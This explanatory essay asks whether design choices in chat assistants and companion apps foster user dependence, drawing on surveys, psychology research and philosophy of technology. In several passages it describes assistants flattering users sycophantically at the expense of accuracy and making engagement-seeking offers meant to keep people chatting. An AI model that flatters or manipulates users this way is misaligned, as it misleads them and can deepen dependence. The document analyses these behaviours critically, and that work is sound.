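# Do the design choices behind chat assistants make users dependent on them?

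## Chat assistants, dependence and the three suspected design choices

A chat assistant is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, help with nearly anything, from tax forms to bereavement. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day.

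Some users of chat assistants come to need them, for comfort or for thinking, and critics blame the way companies build them. They suspect that companies tune assistants to keep people coming back, that having one available at any hour does harm, and that the agreeable personality makes assistants hard to stop using. Critics argue that companies could feasibly have built a different assistant that fewer people would have become dependent on. Philosophers of technology discuss such claims using the term "affordance", which means a possibility for action that a thing offers a particular user in particular circumstances.

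### Where an assistant's behaviour comes from

An assistant's manner has several sources, and a company can change most of them separately. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a large neural network on a vast amount of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has no settled personality and can continue a text in almost any voice.

Most of an assistant's personality comes from training on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant towards answers that the model scores highly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that these preferences come from brief, isolated exchanges, while users may talk to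 the finished assistant for months. An answer that pleases people at first can therefore do them no good over the longer term.

Large developers also write guidelines on how the assistant should behave (how warm to be, when to refuse, what to do if a user seems isolated) and train the model to follow them. The company running the app then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. With different system prompts, the same model can be a terse coding helper in one app and a flirtatious companion in another.

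A chat assistant is a model inside an ordinary software product. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, for example, lets people talk aloud to a model that can draw on its memory of them and on their standing instructions (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Character.AI's characters can start conversations, and the user gets an email notification, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a psychiatrist's review of the field (Vasiliu, 2026). Pricing also matters, because the next message costs nothing under a flat subscription, whereas a daily limit forces the user to stop.

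A company's decisions about its product can matter a great deal to users. When Replika's owner removed erotic role-play from the app, users on one Reddit forum described grief and anger, reactions that Vasiliu likens to withdrawal.

### The three suspects

Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits. An assistant asked how long to boil an egg might answer and then offer to plan the whole brunch. The offer may be meant to help the user or to keep them chatting, and the user can't tell which.

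Another suspected design choice is constant availability. After a quarrel at three in the morning, a user may have no friend awake to talk to, but the assistant replies within seconds. Availability is an odd thing to count as a design choice, though, because nearly all software is available at any hour and a designer would have to deliberately limit it.

The third suspected design choice is the agreeable personality. For example, a user pastes in a furious email to a manager, and the assistant calls it clear and courageous. That reply can reflect two different habits. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Relationship-seeking is acting like a would-be friend, for example by showing emotion, disclosing things about itself and signalling personal investment. The two can occur separately, since a warm assistant can still advise against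 sending the email and an impersonal one can praise it.

Vasiliu reports a similar list of suspected design choices from earlier work: replies that are not fully predictable, instant replies, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable answers. The proposed mechanism involves dopamine, a brain chemical that plays a role in reward, with users learning to associate each notification with something pleasant. This hypothesis comes from a reading of the literature and needs to be tested on users.

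### Reliance, two kinds of dependence, and compulsion

Reliance is regular use of an assistant for a task, and it may be harmless. A nurse who has ChatGPT turn her notes into polite letters every evening relies on it. If she could write the letters herself and wouldn't be bothered by an outage, she isn't dependent on it in any way.

Emotional dependence is feeling a need for a chatbot and distress when separated from it. For example, a Replika user may work and pay the bills without AI but mourn when an update changes the companion's character. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) includes a Norwegian interview study of 25 people in which updates and glitches triggered grief over a lost bond. Practical dependence is losing, or never gaining, the ability or willingness to think, decide or work without the assistant. A student who can no longer start an essay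 alone has this kind of dependence but may feel no attachment to ChatGPT.

Compulsive use is a failure of control, in which a person means to stop but does not. It can occur without affection for the machine. In a study summarised by Neuroscience News, researchers at the University of British Columbia found three patterns of addictive use: role-play, emotional attachment, and endless loops of question and answer. Someone who keeps asking one more question until two in the morning, and regrets it the next day, fits the last of these.

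The kinds also mix. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who built five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them while his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two characters like caring sisters and dropped the love themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. Keeping the chatbot but changing its personality is a curious remedy, though one case cannot establish a cause.

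Researchers have not settled on common terms. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and sorted them into work on compulsive use, cognitive overreliance and emotional dependence, but found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Vasiliu instead ranks the terms by severity, from problematic use to dependence to addiction. This ranking fits poorly with the review's definitions, which require distress or impairment for problematic use but only frequent use and a perceived need for dependence. A contented daily user could therefore count as dependent without meeting the definition of problematic use. The student and the mourning Replika user are also hard to place in such a ranking, since neither has a milder form of the other's problem.

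### What the questionnaires measure

Most researchers measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. The AI chatbot dependence scale has eight statements, one of which is about feeling anxious or uneasy without access to a chatbot. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has eleven, with four possible answers to each. Its developers based it on the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder and tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. It therefore covers the usual signs of a behavioural addiction, such as preoccupation with ChatGPT, loss of control and damage to the rest of life. A third scale, the PUCAI-6, covers mostly the same signs in six statements, which also address withdrawal and tolerance (needing more of the activity to get the same effect).

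Experimenters also use these tools. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and tracked loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, using the Taiwanese scale for the last. Kirk and colleagues used a more direct measure in their trial. They asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and treated the answers as a measure of separation distress.

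To avoid relying on self-report, Phang and colleagues also had a language model check more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as the assistant calling the user "honey" or signs that the user depended on it for emotional support. This method captures what people type or say to the assistant, but not what they feel after closing the app.

A more basic problem is that many of the questionnaires do not measure what the researchers using them think they measure. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed the items in each study. One scale of "AI dependence" combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" (compulsion) with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" (attachment) and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which may only mean that the respondent finds it useful. Three quite different people could therefore get the same total score. Six studies set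 out to examine emotional dependence, but the reviewers judged that only one asked questions that fit that aim. They found that four in effect asked about compulsive use and one used a mixture. Another study in the review took seven of its items from a scale for addiction to fast food.

Headline rates of dependence deserve suspicion for the same reason. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% counted as dependent on AI at the start and 24% a semester later. The study measured dependence with five statements about smartphone addiction, reworded for AI. Neither figure shows how many teenagers would grieve if they lost a chatbot, but the rise is still interesting because the same questions produced both figures.

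### "Addiction" and "attachment"

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists a disorder of chatbot use. Both include gambling disorder, and ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, so an addictive disorder need not involve a drug. Whether chatbot use should be added depends on the evidence, which may not yet be good enough.

A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots fell short of showing either attachment or a distinct addiction. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues judged the studies against strict definitions, which Dolan (2026) sets out in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In psychology, a person attached to a figure wants to stay close to it, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure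 base for exploring the world, and suffers on separation. The tests for problematic use are loss of control, a habit that crowds out the rest of life, and persistence despite real harm. The reviewers accepted that people form bonds with these machines that matter to them.

Much of the reviewers' argument is that researchers have often confused attachment with liking a chatbot, using it often, finding it good company, or feeling a one-sided tie to it, as viewers do to a television presenter. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. That is decent evidence of companionship, but feeling supported falls well short of the four-part test. The reviewers also object to grouping together robots that share a room with their owner, chatbots that follow a script, and apps built on large language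 models, because each creates different conditions for a bond.

The review is small, and its set of studies is not exhaustive. The records of the original search did not survive, so the team rebuilt the set by checking each source again. The review's finding is also easy to overread, because a study that did not examine loss of control cannot show that users had kept it.

Those who use the stronger words cite users' own reports. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that researchers found all six of the usual components of behavioural addiction across 318 posts about teenagers and chatbots. They include withdrawal (sadness or anxiety away from the bot), relapse after attempts to quit, and conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) gives the British Columbia team's view that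 addictive patterns are real and that chatbot design could be partly to blame. These studies show that the components occur but not how common they are, because people who post about their chatbot habits don't represent all users, and six components found across hundreds of posts may not all occur in any one person.

The best argument for the word "attachment" is how close some users feel to their apps. Harvard's D^3 Institute reports that Replika users in one study rated themselves closer to the app than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked theirs below the people in their lives. Closeness alone is not the full four-part bond, but closeness and the grief that follows an update make at least the separation part look well founded for some users of companion apps.

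Vasiliu raises two objections to the term "addiction" that are harder to answer. First, scales built from addiction criteria will tend to indicate addiction whether or not it is present. Second, heavy use may be a way of coping with an earlier problem. Among the Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Vasiliu instead describes a spectrum of problematic use, without proposing a diagnosis.

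Whether "chatbot addiction" is a recognized diagnosis matters less for judging a design than the heated debate suggests. If a warmer personality makes people sadder when they part from the assistant, or ready-made answers leave them less able to write, those are harms even if no diagnostic manual names them. Experimenters can also measure separation distress and loss of skill before and after a change to the assistant, which they cannot yet do for "chatbot addiction".

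### How many people use assistants for emotional support

Estimates of emotional use of chatbots range from under 3% to over 50%, and much of the spread seems to come from how the question is worded. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of American adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Since only half of adults use chatbots, the 10% amounts to about one user in five. The share who get emotional support varies widely by age, from 20% of the youngest adults to 2% of those over 65, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

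Kirk and colleagues got a much higher figure in Britain, where 33% of 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Their question was broader, and regular use was much less common, at 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general assistants and few had used companion apps, so a study limited to Replika would miss most emotional use. The highest figure comes from a George Mason University survey of 507 American adults. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of them used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, a category broad enough to include asking for breathing exercises before an exam.

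The same thing happens with teenagers. Pew found that 12% of American teens use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). In England, researchers asked more than 24,000 secondary school students whether they used chatbots for "mental health support", and 2.7% said they did. Nearly all of those students were also getting help from friends, family or professionals (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*).

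None of these figures measures how many people are dependent. Emotionally dependent users would come from among those who use chatbots for emotional reasons, and Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversation on ChatGPT. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 39% of Americans think chatbots do more to hurt than to help lonely people who use them, while 19% think the reverse. Adults under 30 are the heaviest emotional users, and 49% of them expect harm.

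Practical dependence gets less attention, though many more people suspect it in themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Even if only half of American adults are users, that is nearly a fifth of all adults, about twice the share who told Pew they had ever gone to a chatbot for emotional support.

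## What it means for a technology to have a built-in tendency

Even if everyone who told the Elon University pollsters they were growing overly dependent on chatbots was right, the design of chatbots might not be to blame. People come to depend on satnavs, coffee and relatives, and often the explanation lies mostly in the person or the circumstances. To blame the design, a critic has to claim that something about the product pushes users towards dependence. Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether an object can push people towards anything, and some now put the question in terms of affordances.

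### Affordance, from Gibson to Davis and Chouinard

The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" in the 1970s for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. A bench at an adult's knee height may be at a toddler's chest height, so it affords sitting to the adult and climbing to the toddler. An affordance is therefore a relation between a thing and a creature, and can't be identified by examining the thing alone. In *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, an interview with Laddapong, the sociologist traces the idea partly to Gibson's work on how pilots in the Second World War interacted with their aeroplanes.

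Don Norman brought the term "affordance" into design with his book *The Design of Everyday Things*. He saw the designer as a kind of psychologist, whose job is to make people see from the object itself how to use it. He shifted the emphasis from what people can do with a thing to what they perceive they can do with it. A door that opens only when pushed should have a flat plate on it, because people pull handles.

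In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) propose that an artefact can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. They object to the binary view that an artefact either affords an action or doesn't. The verbs are metaphors for how strongly a design steers users. An app that won't open until the user creates an account demands an account, while a pop-up that asks to send notifications only requests permission. A bright button for the paid version encourages people to upgrade, and a cancellation page four menus deep discourages them from leaving.

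The same design can push some people harder than others. Davis and Chouinard name three conditions that affect this: perception (what a person knows about the technology's functions), dexterity (how well they can operate it), and cultural and institutional legitimacy (how far the people and institutions around them support its use). A chatbot's memory setting is no use to someone who doesn't know it exists. A student whose school bans ChatGPT has less institutional support for using it than one whose teacher assigns it.

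Davis also counts social outcomes among a technology's affordances, so the term covers its effects on people as well as the actions it allows. Without this extension, the concept would fit dependence badly, because becoming dependent is hardly an action that users perform; it happens to them.

### Is technology neutral?

Opponents of the idea that a technology can have a built-in tendency hold that technology is a neutral instrument and only its uses are good or bad. This view is called the neutrality thesis, and its best-known slogan is "guns don't kill people, people kill people." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the thesis grew out of an older view that technology simply increases what people can do, which leaves users to take the blame when something goes wrong. Most philosophers in the field now seem to reject the thesis, but it remains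 popular with engineers and the general public.

Joseph Pitt has given the fullest defence of the thesis that technology is value-neutral. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs his argument as follows. An artefact contains values in any interesting sense only if people can identify those values by examining it. They can't, so artefacts contain values only trivially, if at all.

Pitt mainly criticises a famous account of the road bridges of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner held that the planner Robert Moses had made them too low for buses in order to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. (Historians dispute this.) Pitt challenges the reader to find the racism in the blueprint, which gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed but doesn't mark one number as expressing a value and the other as mere engineering.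 Pitt argues that the value can't be seen or weighed in the finished bridge either, because the bridge is only bricks and stones.

Miller has a good answer to this. A value can be present without being visible, and some designs work better because few people notice them. A city would face protests if it banned homeless people from its benches, but it may avoid protests if it buys benches with raised dividers between the seats. A passer-by can still work out the purpose by wondering what the dividers are for.

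Pitt also argues that machines don't make anyone do anything. If that means that machines rarely compel people, it is mostly true, though Miller points out that a wall around a luxury estate does make the neighbours walk round it. But this doesn't answer critics of chat assistants, who claim only that some designs make people more likely to become dependent, as a steep, dark staircase makes people more likely to fall.

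The claim about triviality is harder to dismiss. Pitt argues that every human decision reflects somebody's values, so finding values in bridge design tells us nothing special about bridges. Miller replies that built things last. Attitudes to race in America changed a great deal after Moses, but the bridges went on stopping buses. This reply doesn't apply well to chat assistants, because a company can change every copy of an assistant overnight, as Replika's owner did when it removed erotic role-play. But the ease of changing software also counts against the company, because if it can quickly remove a harmful feature, it is deciding each day to keep it.

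Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn defend a milder form of neutrality. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, explains it with their example of a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, meaning to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, they die, and if it doesn't, nobody is hurt. The intention and the movement are the same in both cases, but the bomb's presence changes how we should judge the act. Peterson and Spahn therefore accept that technology can affect the moral evaluation of people's actions, but deny that the artefact itself has moral value.

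Critics of chat assistants can accept Peterson and Spahn's view. If one design leaves more people dependent than another, Peterson and Spahn can still say that the company was wrong to choose it, without saying that the software itself is wrong. The critics need to argue that the design causes dependence and that this result is bad, but they don't need a theory of where values reside.

Miller attaches more importance to whether technologies are neutral, and uses the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps to show why. The camps' furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and no means of keeping each person's ashes separate. Miller argues that if such furnaces are neutral, an engineer has to weigh their possible good uses against the bad ones, and that doing so is already a moral mistake. This seems right about furnaces for mass murder, but it has little bearing on a chatbot's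 warm voice or its memory for birthdays. These features do some people good, and designers should weigh their benefits against their harms.

### The sea dyke and the kitchen knife

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and the features they gave it can do so. Engineers build sea dykes to protect people from floods, and a sound dyke can do this, so it embodies safety. A kitchen knife may contribute to health by helping someone prepare vegetables, but it doesn't embody health because its makers designed it for cutting. They also distinguish between the value designers intend, the value the product embodies, and the value people realise when they use it. For example, a well-designed dyke that nobody maintains may still embody safety but fail to protect people.

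This account would suit an assistant's makers. Suppose a company gives its assistant a warm manner to comfort lonely people, and some of those people become unable to do without it. On this account, the comfort is part of the product, and the dependence is an unfortunate result of how some people used it.

Michael Klenk has two objections to the account, and Tollon endorses both. One is that nobody can observe a designer's intention, and guessing it from the product is unreliable because many intentions could lead to the same feature. Design documents help where they exist, but two engineers can make physically identical objects and record quite different purposes for them, and the account doesn't settle whose purpose counts.

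Klenk's other objection is that embodied value could never change, because nobody can alter what the designers intended. An artefact could only lose its value by ceasing to work. Yet people constantly put things to new purposes. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, gives the example of the telephone and the typewriter, which began as equipment to help people with poor hearing or sight.

A defender could reply that adopting a new use is a kind of redesign, with new intentions behind it. That explains the telephone, but not harms that nobody intended at any stage. In Verbeek's example of the revolving door, designers wanted to let people in and keep draughts out, but they also kept out people in wheelchairs. The door isn't broken and nobody is misusing it, so an account that can't attribute the exclusion to the door is missing something important.

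The problem is worse for chat assistants. Training on a preference model's scores can give an assistant a habit that nobody at the company chose or even noticed, so there may be no intention to discover.

### Klenk's alternative, and the problem of too many values

Klenk bases the account on affordances rather than intentions. On this account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. An AK-47 gives almost anyone the ability to kill easily, which we have reason to oppose, so the rifle has negative value whatever its designer wanted. We learn which values an artefact embodies by studying what people can do with it, and those values can change as users and circumstances change.

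Klenk says that an affordance is still an objective property of the thing, and compares it to colour. Calling a tomato red means that it would look red to normal observers in normal light, which is true even when the tomato is in a dark cupboard. In the same way, a rifle affords shooting even while it sits in an unopened crate.

Klenk grades affordances by how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. This answers the objection that on this account everything embodies everything. Someone could kill a person with a spoon, but a spoon rates close to zero for killing on these measures. Without the grading, a spoon would embody killing, and saying that chatbots "afford" dependence would be uninformative.

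This deals with the spoon but depends heavily on the word "normal", which Klenk doesn't expect anyone to define without reference to practical interests. The choice of definition matters for chatbots because the people most at risk of emotional dependence may well be among the few who account for so much of ChatGPT's emotional conversation. If we judge an assistant by its effects on normal users on normal days, we could approve a design that harms the people its critics are worried about.

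Another problem concerns what users are trying to do. Klenk often describes artefacts as making certain actions likelier, but the more careful claim is that they make an outcome likelier *if the user is aiming at it*. That claim suits rifles, but it doesn't suit dependence, because hardly any ChatGPT users aim to lose the ability to write an essay.

### Meaning, force and mediation

Tollon broadly accepts Klenk's account but adds two refinements. The first is that how meaningful an affordance is to a person depends on their history and concerns. One walker may see a forest path as a way out, and another may see it as the way home. Similarly, when a chat assistant ends a reply by saying it is there whenever the user needs to talk, the line means little to someone who asked about sales tax but may mean a great deal to someone recently widowed.

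Tollon's other refinement is that affordances vary in force, from inviting to demanding. A handgun and an AK-47 both afford killing, but the AK-47 does so with more force. Tollon explains this partly by saying that its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, which reintroduces the intentions that Klenk had excluded. A better example in the same paper concerns British pensions. When employers switched from asking workers to opt in to enrolling them unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points. Workers could refuse under either arrangement. Researchers can measure the force of the default by comparing participation under the two arrangements, without knowing what anyone intended.

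Verbeek gives technologies a more active part in what people do than Klenk or Tollon does. Verbeek calls technologies mediators because they help shape how people perceive the world and act in it, amplifying some things and reducing others. Drivers slow down for a speed bump to spare their shock absorbers, and people throw plastic cups away because the cups don't survive washing. In Verbeek's terms, technologies invite some actions and inhibit others. Verbeek attributes these effects jointly to the designer, the user, and the technology itself, which can have effects that neither the designer nor the user foresaw.

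None of this makes the cup a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can believe a technology invites or inhibits actions without attributing moral agency to it. Someone who says a chatbot encourages dependence can hold the company responsible for that without thinking the chatbot wants anything.

Verbeek describes Eternally Yours, a Dutch design collective that set out to make people attached to products. It believed that people throw things away long before they wear out, and hoped that attachment would prevent this waste. One designer made a sofa with a pattern in the fabric that gradually appears as people use it. Another made a heater that needs attention because the owner has to arrange its ceramic shells by hand. The aim was admirable, and it is hard to imagine the sofa harming anyone, so designing for attachment isn't bad in itself. Whether a companion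 app that does the same is harmful depends on what happens to the people who become attached.

Miller objects that Verbeek's approach relies on how people experience a technology, and experiences differ. Verbeek writes that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and felt like someone carrying a heavy broomstick. The American writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered feeling like a superhero. Miller asks which experience is more valid. Perhaps neither is, because a gun can affect a frightened teenager on the street differently from a bored conscript. No single statement about what guns do to people in general can fit both memories, and the same goes for chatbots and their users.

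### Consequences that nobody is aiming at

An older proposal handles dependence better than Klenk's does. In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) calls a consequence built in if it recurs across a technology's central uses. His example is the petrol car. People use cars for commuting, taxi work and racing, and also as museum pieces, barricades and shelters from the rain. No single consequence follows from all of these uses. But driving is the car's central use, since it explains why people keep making cars, and whenever people drive a petrol car, it burns fuel, makes noise and gives off pollutants.

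The definition covers side effects that Klenk's careful version leaves out, such as exhaust fumes, which no driver is trying to produce. Brey describes the consequences as strong tendencies, so they don't have to be inevitable. They occur unless the setting is very unusual or somebody takes special steps to prevent them.

Brey also suggests that built-in consequences are easier to find in things that do something on their own than in hand tools, and in things used in a fixed setting than in things people use everywhere. A bridge 180 centimetres high blocks tall vehicles anywhere, but it keeps one racial group off an island only where it crosses the main road there and that group travels by bus. Brey (2018) concludes that the neutrality thesis works for simple, versatile tools such as hammers but fails for devices with dedicated functions.

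General assistants are hard to classify. They are at least as versatile as a hammer, and people use them in settings as different as tax offices and sickbeds. But they also produce behaviour of their own, such as complimenting users and asking follow-up questions. Companion apps have a narrower purpose, so claims about their effects on users should be easier to establish.

Brey's definition should also cover consequences that occur in only some of a technology's central uses. Exhaust fumes come with practically every drive, but plenty of people use a chatbot daily without becoming dependent on it. If a consequence had to appear in all of an assistant's central uses, no assistant would have a built-in tendency to cause dependence, however many people it harmed. Most people who climb a steep, dark staircase never fall, but they fall more often than they would on a shallow one with a light.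 The test should be whether a consequence occurs more often with a given design than with one the builder could reasonably have chosen instead.

### A working test

A design feature has a built-in tendency to cause an outcome if, for specified users in specified circumstances, it makes that outcome more likely than a feasible alternative would. Anyone who claims that a chat assistant's design has such a tendency should be able to answer five questions.

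1. Compared with which feasible design?
2. For whom?
3. In what circumstances?
4. How strongly?
5. Did anyone intend it, and does that matter?

The comparison also handles the example of the murderous spoon better than an appeal to normal circumstances does. Ordinary spoons are all about equally useless for killing, so no feature of a spoon makes killing more likely. But if kitchen knives with rounded tips would lead to fewer fatal stabbings, then a pointed tip has a built-in tendency towards death, even though cutlers don't intend this. That tendency is only one consideration in judging the design, since cooks have good uses for a pointed tip.

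A chat assistant might end every answer by offering to do more. For example, when a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, the assistant gives instructions and then offers to draw up a cleaning schedule for the whole house.

The assistant's design has to be compared with an alternative. One alternative is an assistant that stops when it has answered. Another offers more help only when the job is plainly unfinished, for example when it has translated half of a letter. Both look feasible, since a developer could try either with a line in the system prompt. Comparing the assistant with no chatbot at all would measure the effect of the whole product, not of this design choice. If technologies always shape what people do, as Verbeek holds, then every version influences the user. An assistant that stops after answering, for example, may leave a hesitant user with half an answer.

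The offer's effect depends on who receives it. Most people asking about a stained carpet will ignore it. A newcomer may benefit because it reveals something they didn't know the assistant could do, which is Davis and Chouinard's condition of perception. When a student asks for help with an outline, the assistant offers to write the introduction, and accepting every time could lead to practical dependence. For someone with nobody else to talk to, the offer may matter mainly because it keeps the conversation going.

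The pull of an assistant's offer to keep talking depends on the circumstances. It is weak at lunchtime if the user has a meeting at one o'clock. After midnight, there may be nothing else to end the conversation, particularly if the user pays a flat subscription. The subject matters too. An offer to keep talking after a user describes a bereavement differs from an offer to write a cleaning schedule, even if the wording is almost identical.

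In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the offer encourages another message rather than demanding one, because the user can close the app without penalty. Measuring how strongly it encourages one would take an experiment in which a company gives the offers to a random half of its users and withholds them from the rest. The researchers would have to measure dependence itself, for example by asking how upset people are when they can't use the assistant, or by testing how well they write without it. Counting messages wouldn't be enough, because a longer conversation may just be a more useful one.

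Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and after three months 600 of those who saw the offers are emotionally dependent, compared with 500 of the others. The offers would have raised the risk from 0.5% to 0.6%. That is a small increase for any one person, but across a hundred million users it would mean 100,000 more dependent people. If all 100 extra cases came from 2,000 people who talk to the assistant every night, though, their risk would have risen by five percentage points, and a company looking only at the overall figure might never notice.

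**Did anyone intend it?** Whether a technology has a tendency doesn't depend on what anyone intended, as with the revolving door. Intention matters for blame. It can also be evidence, since a memo proposing offers of help as a way to increase return visits would give researchers a reason to look for harm. Without such a memo, the feature itself proves little. Miller suggests that an artefact embodies a value if it has features that are necessary for some value-laden function and have no other reasonable justification. Bench dividers may meet that standard, but offers of help don't, because helping people is a reasonable justification for them.

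A company's knowledge can matter as much as its intent. Before the experiment, the company could honestly say that the offers were meant to help, or that they had emerged from training without anyone planning them. Once it has seen the 100 extra cases, it can still argue that the benefits to everyone else are worth the harm, but it can no longer call that harm an accident.

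## The philosophical case against chat assistants, and the replies

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that chat assistants would invite dependence even if no company ran experiments on return visits. They blame the form of the product, a machine that converses, seems to care and is always available. They disagree about which of these features causes the harm, and so about what a better design would look like.

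### Hostile scaffolding

In the philosophy of mind, "scaffolding" means anything outside a person's head that changes the mental demands of a task. For example, a jacket left on the bathroom door handle makes it easier to remember to dress smartly. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, call scaffolding benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and serves someone else's. A badly designed calendar is bad but not hostile, because nobody benefits from the missed appointments.

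Their main example is the casino. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that used a gambler's history to estimate how much that person could lose before giving up. Shortly before this "pain point", a "Luck Ambassador" would arrive with vouchers. Gamblers disliked the interruption, so casinos moved to quieter methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine. Timms and Spurrett stress that their argument applies even though people gamble voluntarily. Someone who came for fun still has to decide every so often whether to stop, and the casino gains if they don't think about it.

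*LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne, 2026) applies the idea to language models that people use as friends. The argument has four steps.

1. A language model used as a friend is scaffolding. It shapes how people behave in the rest of their lives as well as with the model.
2. It damages their overall interests, through addictive dependency, loss of social and moral skills, and less motivation to seek out other people.
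3. The company that builds and refines the product profits from the loneliness that brings people to it.
4. The product is therefore hostile as well as harmful.

Timms and Spurrett take the mechanism behind the claim about addiction from Don Ross, a philosopher and economist. Elephants and baboons get drunk when they find naturally occurring alcohol, but they don't become addicts, because they can't arrange a supply. Humans can, and they have built casinos to supply gambling as well. Ross argues that a gambling addict's brain works normally. It learns from rewards as any mammal's does, but it can't settle on a model of a machine whose payouts are truly random, so it keeps trying.

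Part of this applies to chatbots. Finding a patient listener at the right moment also used to depend partly on luck, and companies now supply one on demand. The part about randomness applies less well, because a chatbot's replies vary but are much more predictable than a lottery. A steady supply isn't enough to cause addiction either, since people with a steady supply of tap water don't become addicted to it.

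The claim about profit is also weaker for chatbots than for slot machines. On average, a gambler loses money on each spin, and the house collects it. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation adds to the company's computing bill and brings in no extra revenue that month. The company gains if the user renews, but dependent and contented users will both probably do so. To show hostility, a critic has to show that the company profits from the harm itself. That should be easier for an app that charges extra for intimacy than for one that charges for help with spreadsheets.

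### A friend who cannot reciprocate

In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue that companion apps can't care about their users, an objection that would remain even if the apps were free. Each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. Replika's website promised a companion "who cares". Drawing on the ethics of care, they argue that caring is a response to another's vulnerability from someone who is vulnerable too. Software can't be hurt and needs nothing, so it can't meet that condition, however good the conversation becomes.

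Users still respond with real feeling, even when they know how the software works. One author felt sorry for a confused, endlessly apologetic Replika and bought it some jeans. The authors conclude that such products draw out emotion and attention that nobody can return, and they call this dehumanising in three ways. First, the user gives sincere care and gets an imitation back, which injures the user's dignity. Second, people who grow used to the imitation may expect less of friendship and treat other people worse. Third, the software replaces humans in companionship and care. The authors accept that some users find solace in these products or gain confidence by practising conversation.

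Most of this is an argument about dignity. If it is right, Replika wrongs even someone who chats to it for ten minutes a week and never thinks of it otherwise. The link to dependence is the appearance of reciprocity. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, treat features such as personal pronouns, turn-taking and affirmation as affordances that simulate a two-way relationship and lead people to trust the chatbot.

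In the journals, one author was not enjoying Replika but kept using it for about 30 minutes after being called to dinner, and attributed this partly to the indicator showing that the bot was "texting". This is a single episode involving an academic who was studying the app, and that version now looks crude. It is useful mainly because it identifies a feature with an obvious alternative. A company could remove the indicator for half its users and measure whether they end their conversations sooner.

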